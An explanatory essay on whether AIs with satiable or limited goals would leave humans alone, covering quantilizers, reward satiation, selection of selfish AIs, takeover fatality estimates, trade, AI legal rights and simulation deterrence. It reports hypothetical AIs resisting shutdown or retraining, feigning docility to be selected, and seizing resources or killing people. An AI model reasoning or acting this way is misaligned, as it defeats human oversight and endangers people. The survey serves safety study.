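*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses oxygen as an example of a want that can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles oxygen at home. If all of an AI's wants were like this, it might need only the output of one power station.

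They don't expect this to happen, because one insatiable want among many would be enough to prevent it. Even a simple want can lead to endless work. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep checking its colour and build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue. An AI whose wants could be satisfied might still need a whole solar system to satisfy them. It would start collecting material on Earth, and if it didn't care about us, it might make the planet uninhabitable in the process.

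An AI that could use more resources will fight for them only if it values the possible gain enough to risk what it already has. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would, for example, choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose an AI has an even chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, we would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. Now suppose, with an invented formula, that its utility is

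U(x) = x / (x + 1)

where x is its share of the universe in millionths. The whole universe is worth almost exactly 1, so an even chance of it is worth just under 1/2. One millionth of the universe is worth 1/2, so that would be enough to buy peace. This AI always prefers more to less, but it is still cheap to satisfy.

The smallest share of the universe that the AI would accept instead of trying to take everything rises with its chance of winning. That share is about nine millionths if the chance is 90 per cent, and about a thousandth if it is 99.9 per cent. An AI that was certain to win would accept nothing less than the whole universe. To accept a smaller share, the AI also has to believe that people will hand it over.

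### Knowing when to stop

An AI that wants a fixed amount of something faces a different problem. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 if it has at least 100 paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. It has made them, counted them, and is 99.9 per cent sure that there are 100. If it counts again with a better camera, it can become 99.99 per cent sure, which raises its expected utility by

0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

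A pure maximiser with nothing better to do will count again. It will then look for a way to gain the next 0.00009.

The AI's designers could stop it by penalising effort. If any further work carries a penalty of 0.001, counting again would leave the AI worse off by 0.0001, and even reaching perfect certainty would only cancel out the penalty. Or they could tell it to stop once it is 99 per cent sure, in which case it would already have stopped. An agent with a stopping rule like this is called a satisficer, because it accepts any option that is good enough.

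Both solutions have loopholes. If the penalty covers only the AI's own work, the AI might incur a penalty of 0.0001 to set up a second machine that counts forever. The stopping rule sets when the AI stops but doesn't restrict how it gets there. The AI could become 99 per cent sure of having 100 paperclips by ordering a box or by taking over the company that makes them.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could reach its threshold by turning into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

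E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

The exception is when others punish the agent for being a maximiser. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their programming very carefully rules this out.

One of his readers gave the example of Sally the Satisficer, a game show contestant who wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected total is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the coin toss.

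Another reader objected that Sally has a badly designed goal. If her utility function treated 10 paperclips as no better than 9, she would gain nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong answered that she would then already be a maximiser, with a utility function that stops rising. They agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words. But an agent like that is the one that keeps counting its paperclips, so changing the definition replaces one problem with another.

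Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximiser would often be good enough for a satisficer. It doesn't show that a satisficer would choose to become one, because ordering a box of paperclips is usually good enough too. The satisficer's choice depends on which acceptable option it finds first, which its stopping rule doesn't determine.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent that would usually find the ordinary option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her proposal, the quantilizer. It starts with a probability distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each of them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random:

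P(a) = γ(a) / q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the human. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that a human might take.

Suppose a human is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. One of them would be a disaster, but a flaw in the AI's utility function gives it the highest score. The human picks it one time in 1,000, and a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it picks the disaster one time in 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

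No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the human. So if c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the human

With q = 0.1 the expected harm is at most 10 times as high, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more utility within the same limit. The limit even helps with Armstrong's worry, because if humans almost never respond to a task by building a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

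The protection comes from γ, and choosing less than the best is not enough by itself. The theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also cover quantilizers. Suppose the agent in the corridor has one outcome behind the switch and three in the room, and picks at random from its two favourites. If all four outcomes are equally probable under γ and we know nothing about the agent's desires, we should still expect it to enter the room three times in four.

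So the designers have to supply a distribution that is safe to sample from thousands of times. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that we don't know how to write one down and considers training a model on human actions instead. Such a model rarely produces plans beyond human ability, and lowering q to get more impressive ones weakens the guarantee. Forethought also says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

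Small risks also add up. MIRI says that quantilizers do badly when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly. A one per cent chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63 per cent chance over 100 independent decisions.

The guarantee also assumes that the utility function misses only harms. *when to use quantilization* considers a function that can miss both harms and benefits of any size. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never takes the lowest-scoring 90 per cent of human actions, and some of those might have had enormous benefits that the function omits. In that case, only pure imitation guarantees a result no worse than the human's, and an imitator may think faster than us but not better.

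Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any kind of limited effort would last. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing it a little, stopping at the right point and never building anything that pushes harder. They base this on their reading of the theoretical research to date and don't offer a proof. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they add that companies won't make lazy AIs because customers don't want them. That is true of an AI that does half of what a customer asked for, but few customers would pay for an AI to count the same 100 paperclips a million times.

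### Goals that end soon or stay in one place

Gallow's milk-delivery AI doesn't need a separate limit on its goal, because its job ends when the milk reaches the front door. This protects us from plans that take longer than the delivery, but not from harm the AI does on the way, as in the example of the neighbour's vegetable patch. An ordinary delivery robot can't do much damage in twenty minutes, but a superintelligence might turn every traffic light in the city green for its own van. We also lose the protection if the AI wants to deliver milk as fast as possible every morning from now on. It would then have a reason to build its own road, buy cows and make sure that nobody switched it off overnight.

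A goal can also last for years but concern only one small thing. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests giving an AI a desire for a tungsten cube to stay on the desk of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Its utility would be

U = ∫ e^(−0.231t) × C(t) dt

where t is the time in years from now, and C(t) is 1 while the cube is on the desk and 0 otherwise. Each year counts for about 21 per cent less than the one before, so half of the possible utility comes from the first three years. People can provide almost all of it by leaving the cube alone.

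The AI would still care what people did to the cube. Anyone able to steal it could threaten to do so unless the AI obeyed. And if the AI came to think it could protect the cube more reliably than Anthropic's staff could, it would have a reason to take control of the office.

### An AI that wants a high score

Developers train AIs with numerical rewards, so an AI might come to want the reward itself. The reward is only a number in a computer. An AI that could set it to the highest possible value might have no further use for the outside world, like the agent counting sheep in Dreamland.

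But that number is stored in a physical machine, which people can reset or switch off. If the AI's goal is to keep its reward high, it has a reason to protect the machine, first from people and then from floods and asteroids. If the number has no maximum, the AI also has a reason to get more memory to store a larger one. A goal that is only about the AI's internal states can therefore still lead it to seek control over its surroundings.

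Whether an AI's alien goals compete with ours depends largely on how far ahead the AI looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a classic reward-seeker that wants a high reward only on the current episode, which is roughly the task in front of it. Two AI safety researchers who write as Anders and Alex think that training by trial and error is most likely to produce this kind of AI. But they also think such training is moderately likely to produce AIs that want reward beyond the current episode and cooperate during training to protect that goal.

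Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests giving a short-sighted AI the reward it wants. It compares this desire to hunger. Nearly anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat, but hunger does little harm where food is easy to get. Developers could promise the AI nearly the maximum reward for every task in which they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work.

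Suppose a successful takeover would give the AI a reward of 1 and a failed one would give it 0. Let s be the reward that the developers promise, f the AI's confidence that they will keep their word, and p its chance of taking over successfully. It has no reason to try unless

p > s × f

If s is 0.99 and f is 0.9, the AI would need a chance of more than 89 per cent. If it expected an average reward of only 0.4 for honest work, 41 per cent would be enough.

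Redwood Research doesn't expect this to work for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, since p would then be close to 1. The approach could also backfire if the AI had a second, more ambitious goal. Suppose reward accounts for 90 per cent of what the AI wants and long-term power for the other 10 per cent. Once people satisfy its desire for reward, it has only power left to work towards, although it could still lose the reward if they catch it seeking power.

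Developers also need to find out what the AI wants, and it may not tell them. In a small trial, a researcher offered Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a choice of payments. It generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two runs it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task. It's hard to know whether to believe an AI that denies having preferences.

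Finally, people other than the developers may be able to offer the AI rewards. Redwood Research also considers outsiders who promise to reward the AI much later, or to run many copies of it in simulations with different rewards. An AI that took such offers seriously might work for whoever made the best one.

### Goals about how to act

An AI might care about what it does rather than what results. For example, two AIs might both value keeping promises, but one wants to keep each promise when it falls due, while the other wants to have kept as many promises as possible by the end of time. The first has no reason to make more promises, but the second has a reason to survive for as long as it can and spend that time making billions of promises that are easy to keep.

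Both AIs keep their promises while people are watching, so it may be hard to make sure that training produces the right one. Even the right one's goals may have loopholes. For example, an AI that wants never to harm anybody itself may not mind building a machine that does.

An AI that only kept promises would also not be much use. Companies want results, so they are likely to give their AIs a goal about results and add rules that limit how the AIs pursue it. They would then be relying on the AIs to follow those rules even when breaking them would help achieve the goal.

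In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a useful AI could be as passive as a screwdriver, which doesn't go on turning screws after you put it down. They note that many people who seem lazy grab resources eagerly in a board game, and suggest that these people might be just as eager in life if it were as easy. But they also stop when the game is over, and few of them try to steal the other players' pieces. So the example also shows that an agent can compete hard within limits it accepts.

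### Would one expansionist AI be enough?

Even if most AIs had goals that left people alone, some might not. In 2026, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, and the AI researcher Craig Kaplan discussed whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive alongside a "Caesar" AI with the goal of conquering the universe.

Suppose there are 1,000 AIs with one unit of resources each. All but one are content with what they have. The other, Caesar, doubles its holdings every year by taking unclaimed resources. After ten years it has 1,024 units, more than the other 999 AIs combined, without having attacked anyone.

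This assumes that nobody interferes. After the first year Caesar has only 2 units against 999, so the others could probably stop it if they noticed what it was doing and cared. The milk AI wouldn't care, because it would have finished its delivery. The AI with the tungsten cube might care, since Caesar could eventually want the desk. So an AI with the least dangerous goals can also be the least useful for restraining others, unless people give it that job.

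An AI assigned to guard against Caesar would need enough power to do it, and that power would itself be a risk. Kaplan hopes to reduce this risk by having many AIs check one another's work faster than humans could. Whoever does the guarding, the earliest systems would have an advantage, because they and their owners would already control most of the computers when a new AI appeared. That advantage would matter little if attacking were much easier than defending, or if the new AI were suddenly far more capable than the rest.

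### Which AIs get copied?

Ambitious AIs could become more common over time, so there might be more than one. Hendrycks (2023), an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this is likely. He expects many AIs to develop gradually rather than one to suddenly pull ahead.

Natural selection needs only three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs meet all three, because they have different abilities and goals, developers build new versions from old ones, and people copy the successful ones more. AI generations could be very short, so selection might do in a year what takes thousands of years in animals.

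Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs. Lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. He imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has every option the first has, plus others, so he expects it to make more money and attract more imitators.

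The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how a trait spreads. If copies are exact, the average value of a trait z changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the number of copies each individual leaves and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose 10 AIs in 100 are expansionist (z = 1) and the other 90 are content (z = 0). Each expansionist leaves 3 copies and each content AI leaves 2. The covariance is 0.09 and w̄ is 2.1, so the expansionists' share rises by about 4 percentage points, from 10 per cent to just over 14. If this continues, they are in the majority after six generations.

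But suppose customers prefer AIs that stay within bounds, so that each content AI leaves 3 copies and each expansionist only 1. The covariance is then −0.18, and the expansionists' share falls to less than 4 per cent in one generation. The equation holds in both cases. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on which AIs people and companies will copy, which no law of evolution determines.

For now, developers and users make most of the choices about which AIs spread, as farmers do with cattle. Hendrycks himself lists being useful to the user as a trait that would help an AI spread. One of his main examples of evolution outside biology is Chrome replacing Internet Explorer, which it did largely by working better for users. Companies also have reason to avoid an AI that breaks the law, because they may have to pay the fines.

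Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. He often counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves a person jobless, even if it intends no harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, even includes AIs that help people develop AIs that are more intelligent but also harder to understand. Selection could favour selfishness in this sense without producing any AI that wanted to conquer people. People could still lose control gradually, as companies handed one decision after another to AIs.

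Hendrycks replies that people won't always do the choosing. If companies leave the design of new AIs to existing ones, customers' preferences will matter less, and AIs that are good at spreading will become more common. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this kind of competition, but he thinks companies and countries that hold back will probably lose to those that don't.

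Hendrycks also notes that merely appearing useful can help an AI spread. Redwood Research points out that a competent AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would try to get itself selected, because it could make more of them once people gave it influence. If users preferred docile AIs, it would act docile. An AI that only wanted to deliver today's milk would have no reason to pretend, so it might seem less obliging than the paperclip AI.

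## Might an AI that controls the resources still spare or help humans?

Suppose an AI like Caesar controls nearly all the energy and matter in the solar system, and nobody can take them back. Some people think we would still be fairly safe, because the solar system is enormous and we need only a tiny part of it.

### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky worked out how tiny in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell, but leaves a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. If the Earth has radius r and its distance from the Sun is R, its share of the sunlight is

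πr² / 4πR² = r² / 4R²

With r = 6.4 million metres and R = 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the AI would lose less than a billionth of its sunlight through the gap. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who made his fortune in luxury goods, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't spend $77 on just anything. His fortune would cover fewer than three billion purchases of that size, and there are far more possible things to buy. Whether he buys something depends on whether he wants it, and we can't infer that from the size of his fortune.

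Yudkowsky answers only the argument that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is big. Letting sunlight through to Earth would leave the AI with slightly less energy for everything else, so it would need a reason to do so. If it had one, its sparing us wouldn't depend on the solar system being big. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone.

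If sparing humans would use few of the AI's resources, a very weak reason could be enough for it to do so, though he is right that it would still need a reason. The AI might care slightly about people, gain something by trading with them, or suspect that somebody is testing it.

### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares has explained why an AI with none of these reasons would kill us. It could use the Earth as well as the Sun. Burning plants and animals for energy early on would help it launch its probes sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. Any plants and animals it left alone would freeze once it had enclosed the Sun. He and Yudkowsky also argue in their book that humans who had built one superintelligence could build a rival.

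One of his readers objected that the energy in living things took a long time to build up and that the AI could burn it only once. The gain would then be small, but an indifferent AI would still take it if it outweighed the effort of collecting it. The danger that humans might build a rival AI is a weaker reason to kill everyone. Another reader pointed out that the AI would have more to fear from rivals built by other AIs. An AI that ruled the world could also confiscate our computer chips instead of killing us, although killing us might still be less trouble than guarding us.

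The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and most of those left are there because people enjoy having them. Soares agrees that an AI that enjoyed having us around would spare us too, but he doesn't expect developers to manage to make one.

### A trillionth part of kindness

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks an AI might well be kind enough to spare us without anyone having planned it. By kindness he means caring, at least slightly, whether weaker creatures get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to this. As he reads Soares and Yudkowsky, they are about 90 per cent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the one intelligent species we have observed, and he doesn't see how anyone could be so confident that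 an AI would turn out that way.

He also expects an AI to have many messy preferences, any of which could be kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has 200 unrelated preferences and each has a 1 per cent chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. It would be lower if the preferences all had the same source, because they would then tend to be kind or unkind together. Yudkowsky and Soares reason in much the same way when they expect at least one of an AI's many preferences to be insatiable. Both arguments could be right, in which case the AI would take almost everything and leave us a little.

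Training tends to remove traits that make an AI perform worse, but giving away a trillionth of its resources would hardly affect its performance. Training might even encourage kindness, since AIs learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and do better in training when they treat people well. Christiano finds one opposing argument more persuasive, which is that evolution gave us our feelings before we were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer. He accepts that an AI would lose its kindness if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

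The comparison with humans is only partly comforting, because we spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano replies that we kill cows because it helps us get something we want, and that we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. So a trillionth part of kindness might protect us from an AI with almost nothing to gain by killing us, but not from one that found our deaths useful. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

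### Kindness that we would hate

Soares replied that an AI could care about what we want in many ways, most of which would not go well for us. It might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and then have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. He doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for.

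Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. If we were trying to help some creatures and they told us our plan was as bad as murder, most of us would try something else. We could also leave them alone. He doesn't think an AI would need a complete theory of human welfare to do the same.

Oliver Habryka, who joined the discussion, doubted that an AI would stay kind to humans after much reflection. It might still be kind, but decide that it had no special reason to favour the creatures that happened to exist already, and replace us with others it found more deserving. For instance, an AI trained on human writing might prefer beings that were better at producing such writing.

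By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people and change them to suit itself, and he put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more. Christiano's reply about asking people what they want is good if the AI cares about their answer. But an AI that cares only about having contented humans might find it easier to alter their brains.

### How many people would die?

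In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, tries to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He describes three ways the AIs might kill people on a large scale.

- *Industrial growth*: the AIs build so much industry that they boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. He gives this a 25 per cent chance of killing a large fraction of people, which includes a 15 per cent chance of extinction.
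- *The takeover itself*: the AIs kill people in order to win, or to stay in control afterwards. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone.
- *A wish to kill*: the AIs want people dead, or want to do something to them that is about as bad. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of killing many people and a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone.

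Altogether he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

A little kindness would help mainly with the first of these dangers. Greenblatt thinks the main downside for the AIs of keeping people alive would be delay, because they would have to build their factories and probes more carefully. He expects a delay of less than a month, and almost certainly less than a year. That would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. They would lose even less if they kept people in a shelter and destroyed the rest of the biosphere.

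AIs in a hurry would give up more by protecting people. Suppose several AIs are racing to expand and each can double its industry every month. One that stops for a month to protect people ends up half the size of its rivals. Unless the AIs agree to wait for one another, the kind ones may lose control to the others. Greenblatt also mentions AIs that are simply impatient, and AIs that would like to save people but never get round to it, just as people often neglect small things they would be glad to do.

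One of his readers thought he had misunderstood what it means to care slightly. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them and still not give up a galaxy to save us. If it can reach billions of galaxies, even a billionth of its resources might be a whole galaxy.

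Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent is willing to give up a small share of what it has, however rich it becomes. He doubts that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions mainly by the total good they do, would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

A comment on Redwood Research's copy of the notes illustrates the disagreement with an AI that gets 1,000 points for every star it uses and loses 1 point for every living person it kills. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. That is far more than our solar system but far less than a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Whether this AI would spare us depends on how much our presence slowed it down.

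The commenter doesn't expect an AI to turn out like this. He puts the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to keep us alive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, mostly because it might trade with aliens who wanted us saved. Greenblatt, who also counted rewards from others as well as kindness, had put it at about 85 per cent. They were estimating nearly the same thing about an AI that nobody has built, and neither had a way to measure it.

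In a comment on Soares's argument, Greenblatt lowered his earlier estimates to about a 40 per cent chance that AIs which took over would kill more than half of all people, and a 20 per cent chance that they would kill more than 99 per cent. After publishing the notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, from 25 to perhaps 35 per cent, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25 per cent. He gave only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about us for our own sake to spend even one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping us alive.

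The takeover itself may be most dangerous if the AI is only slightly stronger than humanity. An AI with overwhelming power could ignore us, but a weaker one would have to worry about missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, and a virus that killed most people would make its plans much safer. Greenblatt notes that successful coups often kill surprisingly few people, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response. But other readers pointed out that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, and an AI with enough robots might not want one.

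### Hotdogs, buns and farmland

An AI that didn't care about us at all might still keep us alive if it gained by trading with us. It could gain even if it was better than us at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, which need these amounts of labour:

| | 10 hotdogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
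| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia is faster at making both, but it gives up more buns for every hotdog it makes than Sylvania does, so it saves time by trading buns for some of its hotdogs.

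This shows that trading is better for Freedonia than leaving Sylvania alone, but not that it is better than conquest. Suppose Freedonia could seize Sylvania's farmland with two hours of work, and the land would then save it five hours. It would gain three hours by conquest and only one by trade.

Yudkowsky compares humans to horses. Horses could still pull things after people had cars, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and many were sent to glue factories. For trade to protect us from an indifferent AI, our work has to be worth more to it than whatever it could make from our land and sunlight, minus the resources it would use to take them. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if humans were the best possible use of that sunlight.

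### Trade or steal?

Conquest can also hurt the conqueror, because people who have lost everything may stop producing anything worth taking. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues from this that even a very powerful AI might not rob us completely. Thompson imagines an AI that wants zinc for its paperclips and doesn't care about human welfare. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it.

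In his first model, people are still strong enough to punish theft. The AI gets S if it steals and goes unpunished, E if it trades, and −P if people punish it, where S > E > −P. If the AI steals, people lose H if they let it go and C if they punish it. The AI moves first and knows all these numbers, so it trades only if it expects people to carry out the punishment, which they will do if

C < H

An AI that controlled most of the world's resources would not be afraid of our courts. Thompson therefore considers an AI that people can't punish or escape from. It can take everything today, which gives it S now but only s in every later period, because people have lost both the means and the motive to produce. Or it can tax them, which gives it a moderate amount T in every period. He assumes that S > T > s. If the AI values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain today, it will prefer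 to tax if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI will then tax people if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital mind to be more patient than that, because it needn't die. It would leave people enough to go on working, as a sensible dictator would.

The result depends on what happens after the theft. If the AI could put its own robots in the zinc mines, it might get 60 in every later period instead of 10. That is more than the tax would bring, so the AI would take everything, however patient it was. Thompson replies that the AI's time might be too valuable to spend on work such as mining, so it would do better to leave that to us. But this is the comparative advantage argument again, and it doesn't protect us if the AI can build a robot that needs less land and energy than a human miner.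 A patient AI would also have more reason than an impatient one to build such a robot, even if it took decades to recover the resources spent on it.

Thompson considers two other situations. If there are several powerful AIs, people may be able to move to one that takes less, which gives the others a reason not to drive them away. If an AI has only one chance to take anything from people, people can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may have to pay in advance. If trading is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay as long as it values a slightly later reward at least 6/10 as much as the same reward now.

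He concludes that we would lose everything only if the AI was impatient and we could neither punish it nor escape from it. But we could also lose everything to a patient AI that had no use for our work, because refusing to work would not be much of a threat. Thompson suggests that people might pay such an AI to limit the damage it did, but they could do this only if they still had something it wanted.

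### Would legal rights keep the peace?

If trade protects us better while we are still strong, it makes sense to start early. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. The proposal is meant to protect humans from moderately powerful AIs whose goals conflict with ours, and it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

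Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals match the company's by only 40 per cent and a replacement would match them by 80 per cent, the company has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein think that this would trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. The numbers below are invented, with the humans' payoff first and the AI's second:

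| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and only 3 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. The AI faces the same payoffs. So both attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 by staying peaceful.

Humans and an AI can't secure peace just by signing a treaty, because if either side broke it and won, the other would be unable to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that gives an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a disease. Salib and Goldstein argue that each deal leaves both sides better off, and that the long series of future deals would be worth more than a victory that ended them. In the earlier example, if trade adds 4 to each side's payoff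 when both stay peaceful, each gets 7, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

However, if each side expects the other to attack, both still do better by attacking, because that yields 1 instead of 0. Rights could therefore make peace stable once it existed, but humans and AIs would still need some reason to trust each other at the start.

Salib and Goldstein raise two objections to the seemingly simpler option of giving AIs a right not to be shut down: people couldn't credibly promise to go on respecting it as AIs became more capable, and it would help AIs only at people's expense. They also doubt that threats of punishment would work without property rights. An AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing to lose unless it owns something, in which case it can be fined.

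Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are not a complete solution. If an AI grew strong enough to gain a payoff of 10 from attacking, a payoff of 7 from trade would not deter it, and it might have used its earnings from trade to become that strong. They think that the rights would still do more good than harm on average, and that human work will remain useful to AIs for longer than many people expect. Even so, rights are more useful for preventing a takeover than for helping humans survive one.

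### An AI that suspects a test

An AI that has taken over the world might not be sure that the world is real. Developers test AIs in artificial situations, so an AI that seems to have defeated humanity has some reason to suspect that it is being watched. Today's developers probably couldn't keep up the illusion for long. But a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies might, and Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, bases an argument on this possibility. He traces the idea back to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. The argument goes like this:

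1. Somewhere, a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and comes to control a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, and makes them realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
3. If the simulated AI spares its humans and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. If not, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.
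4. An AI that takes over a real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it spares the humans in case it is.

Let q be the probability, in the AI's view, that it is in such a simulation. If the world is real, sparing the Earth costs the AI one planet. If the world is simulated, it gains ten. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare us if

10q > 1 − q

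which is true if q is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. *Alignment by default* makes a similar argument and points out that, since sparing us would probably cost very little, a very low probability of being in a simulation might be enough.

The probability the AI needs depends on how much it would give up compared with the reward. If keeping people alive delayed the AI's expansion and made it lose a galaxy, ten planets would be too small a reward. The civilisation would have to offer rewards on the scale of galaxies, and fewer of its citizens might want to give that much.

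Matolcsi requires the AI to rewrite its code before it is clever enough to find out whether the world is real. It loses the reward if it starts to investigate first. Without this rule, it could behave well for a few years, conclude that nobody was watching, and then kill everyone.

One of Soares's objections involves the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which history constantly splits into branches. People in branches where humanity built a safe AI could run simulations to protect people in branches where it didn't, but Soares argues that there may be very few successful branches. If success from here would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would succeed. The survivors couldn't secure a single star for the rest of us even if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi doubts that our chances are so poor, and adds that the successful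 branches could have split from ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was much less settled.

Soares also thinks the winners might prefer to use their planets for other things, and that they couldn't guess what an AI in another branch would want. Matolcsi answers that only a few people would need to contribute, and promises to be one of them if he lives to see such a future. The simulators also wouldn't have to guess, because they could learn what the AI wanted by watching the simulated one.

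Other simulators might reward something else. Some readers of Greenblatt's notes suggested that aliens might offer more for a frozen copy of humanity than for a free one. An AI that took these possibilities seriously would have to guess who might reward it and for what. If it gave them no weight, perhaps because it cared only about the world it could see, they would give it no reason to change its plans.

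### Surviving without a say

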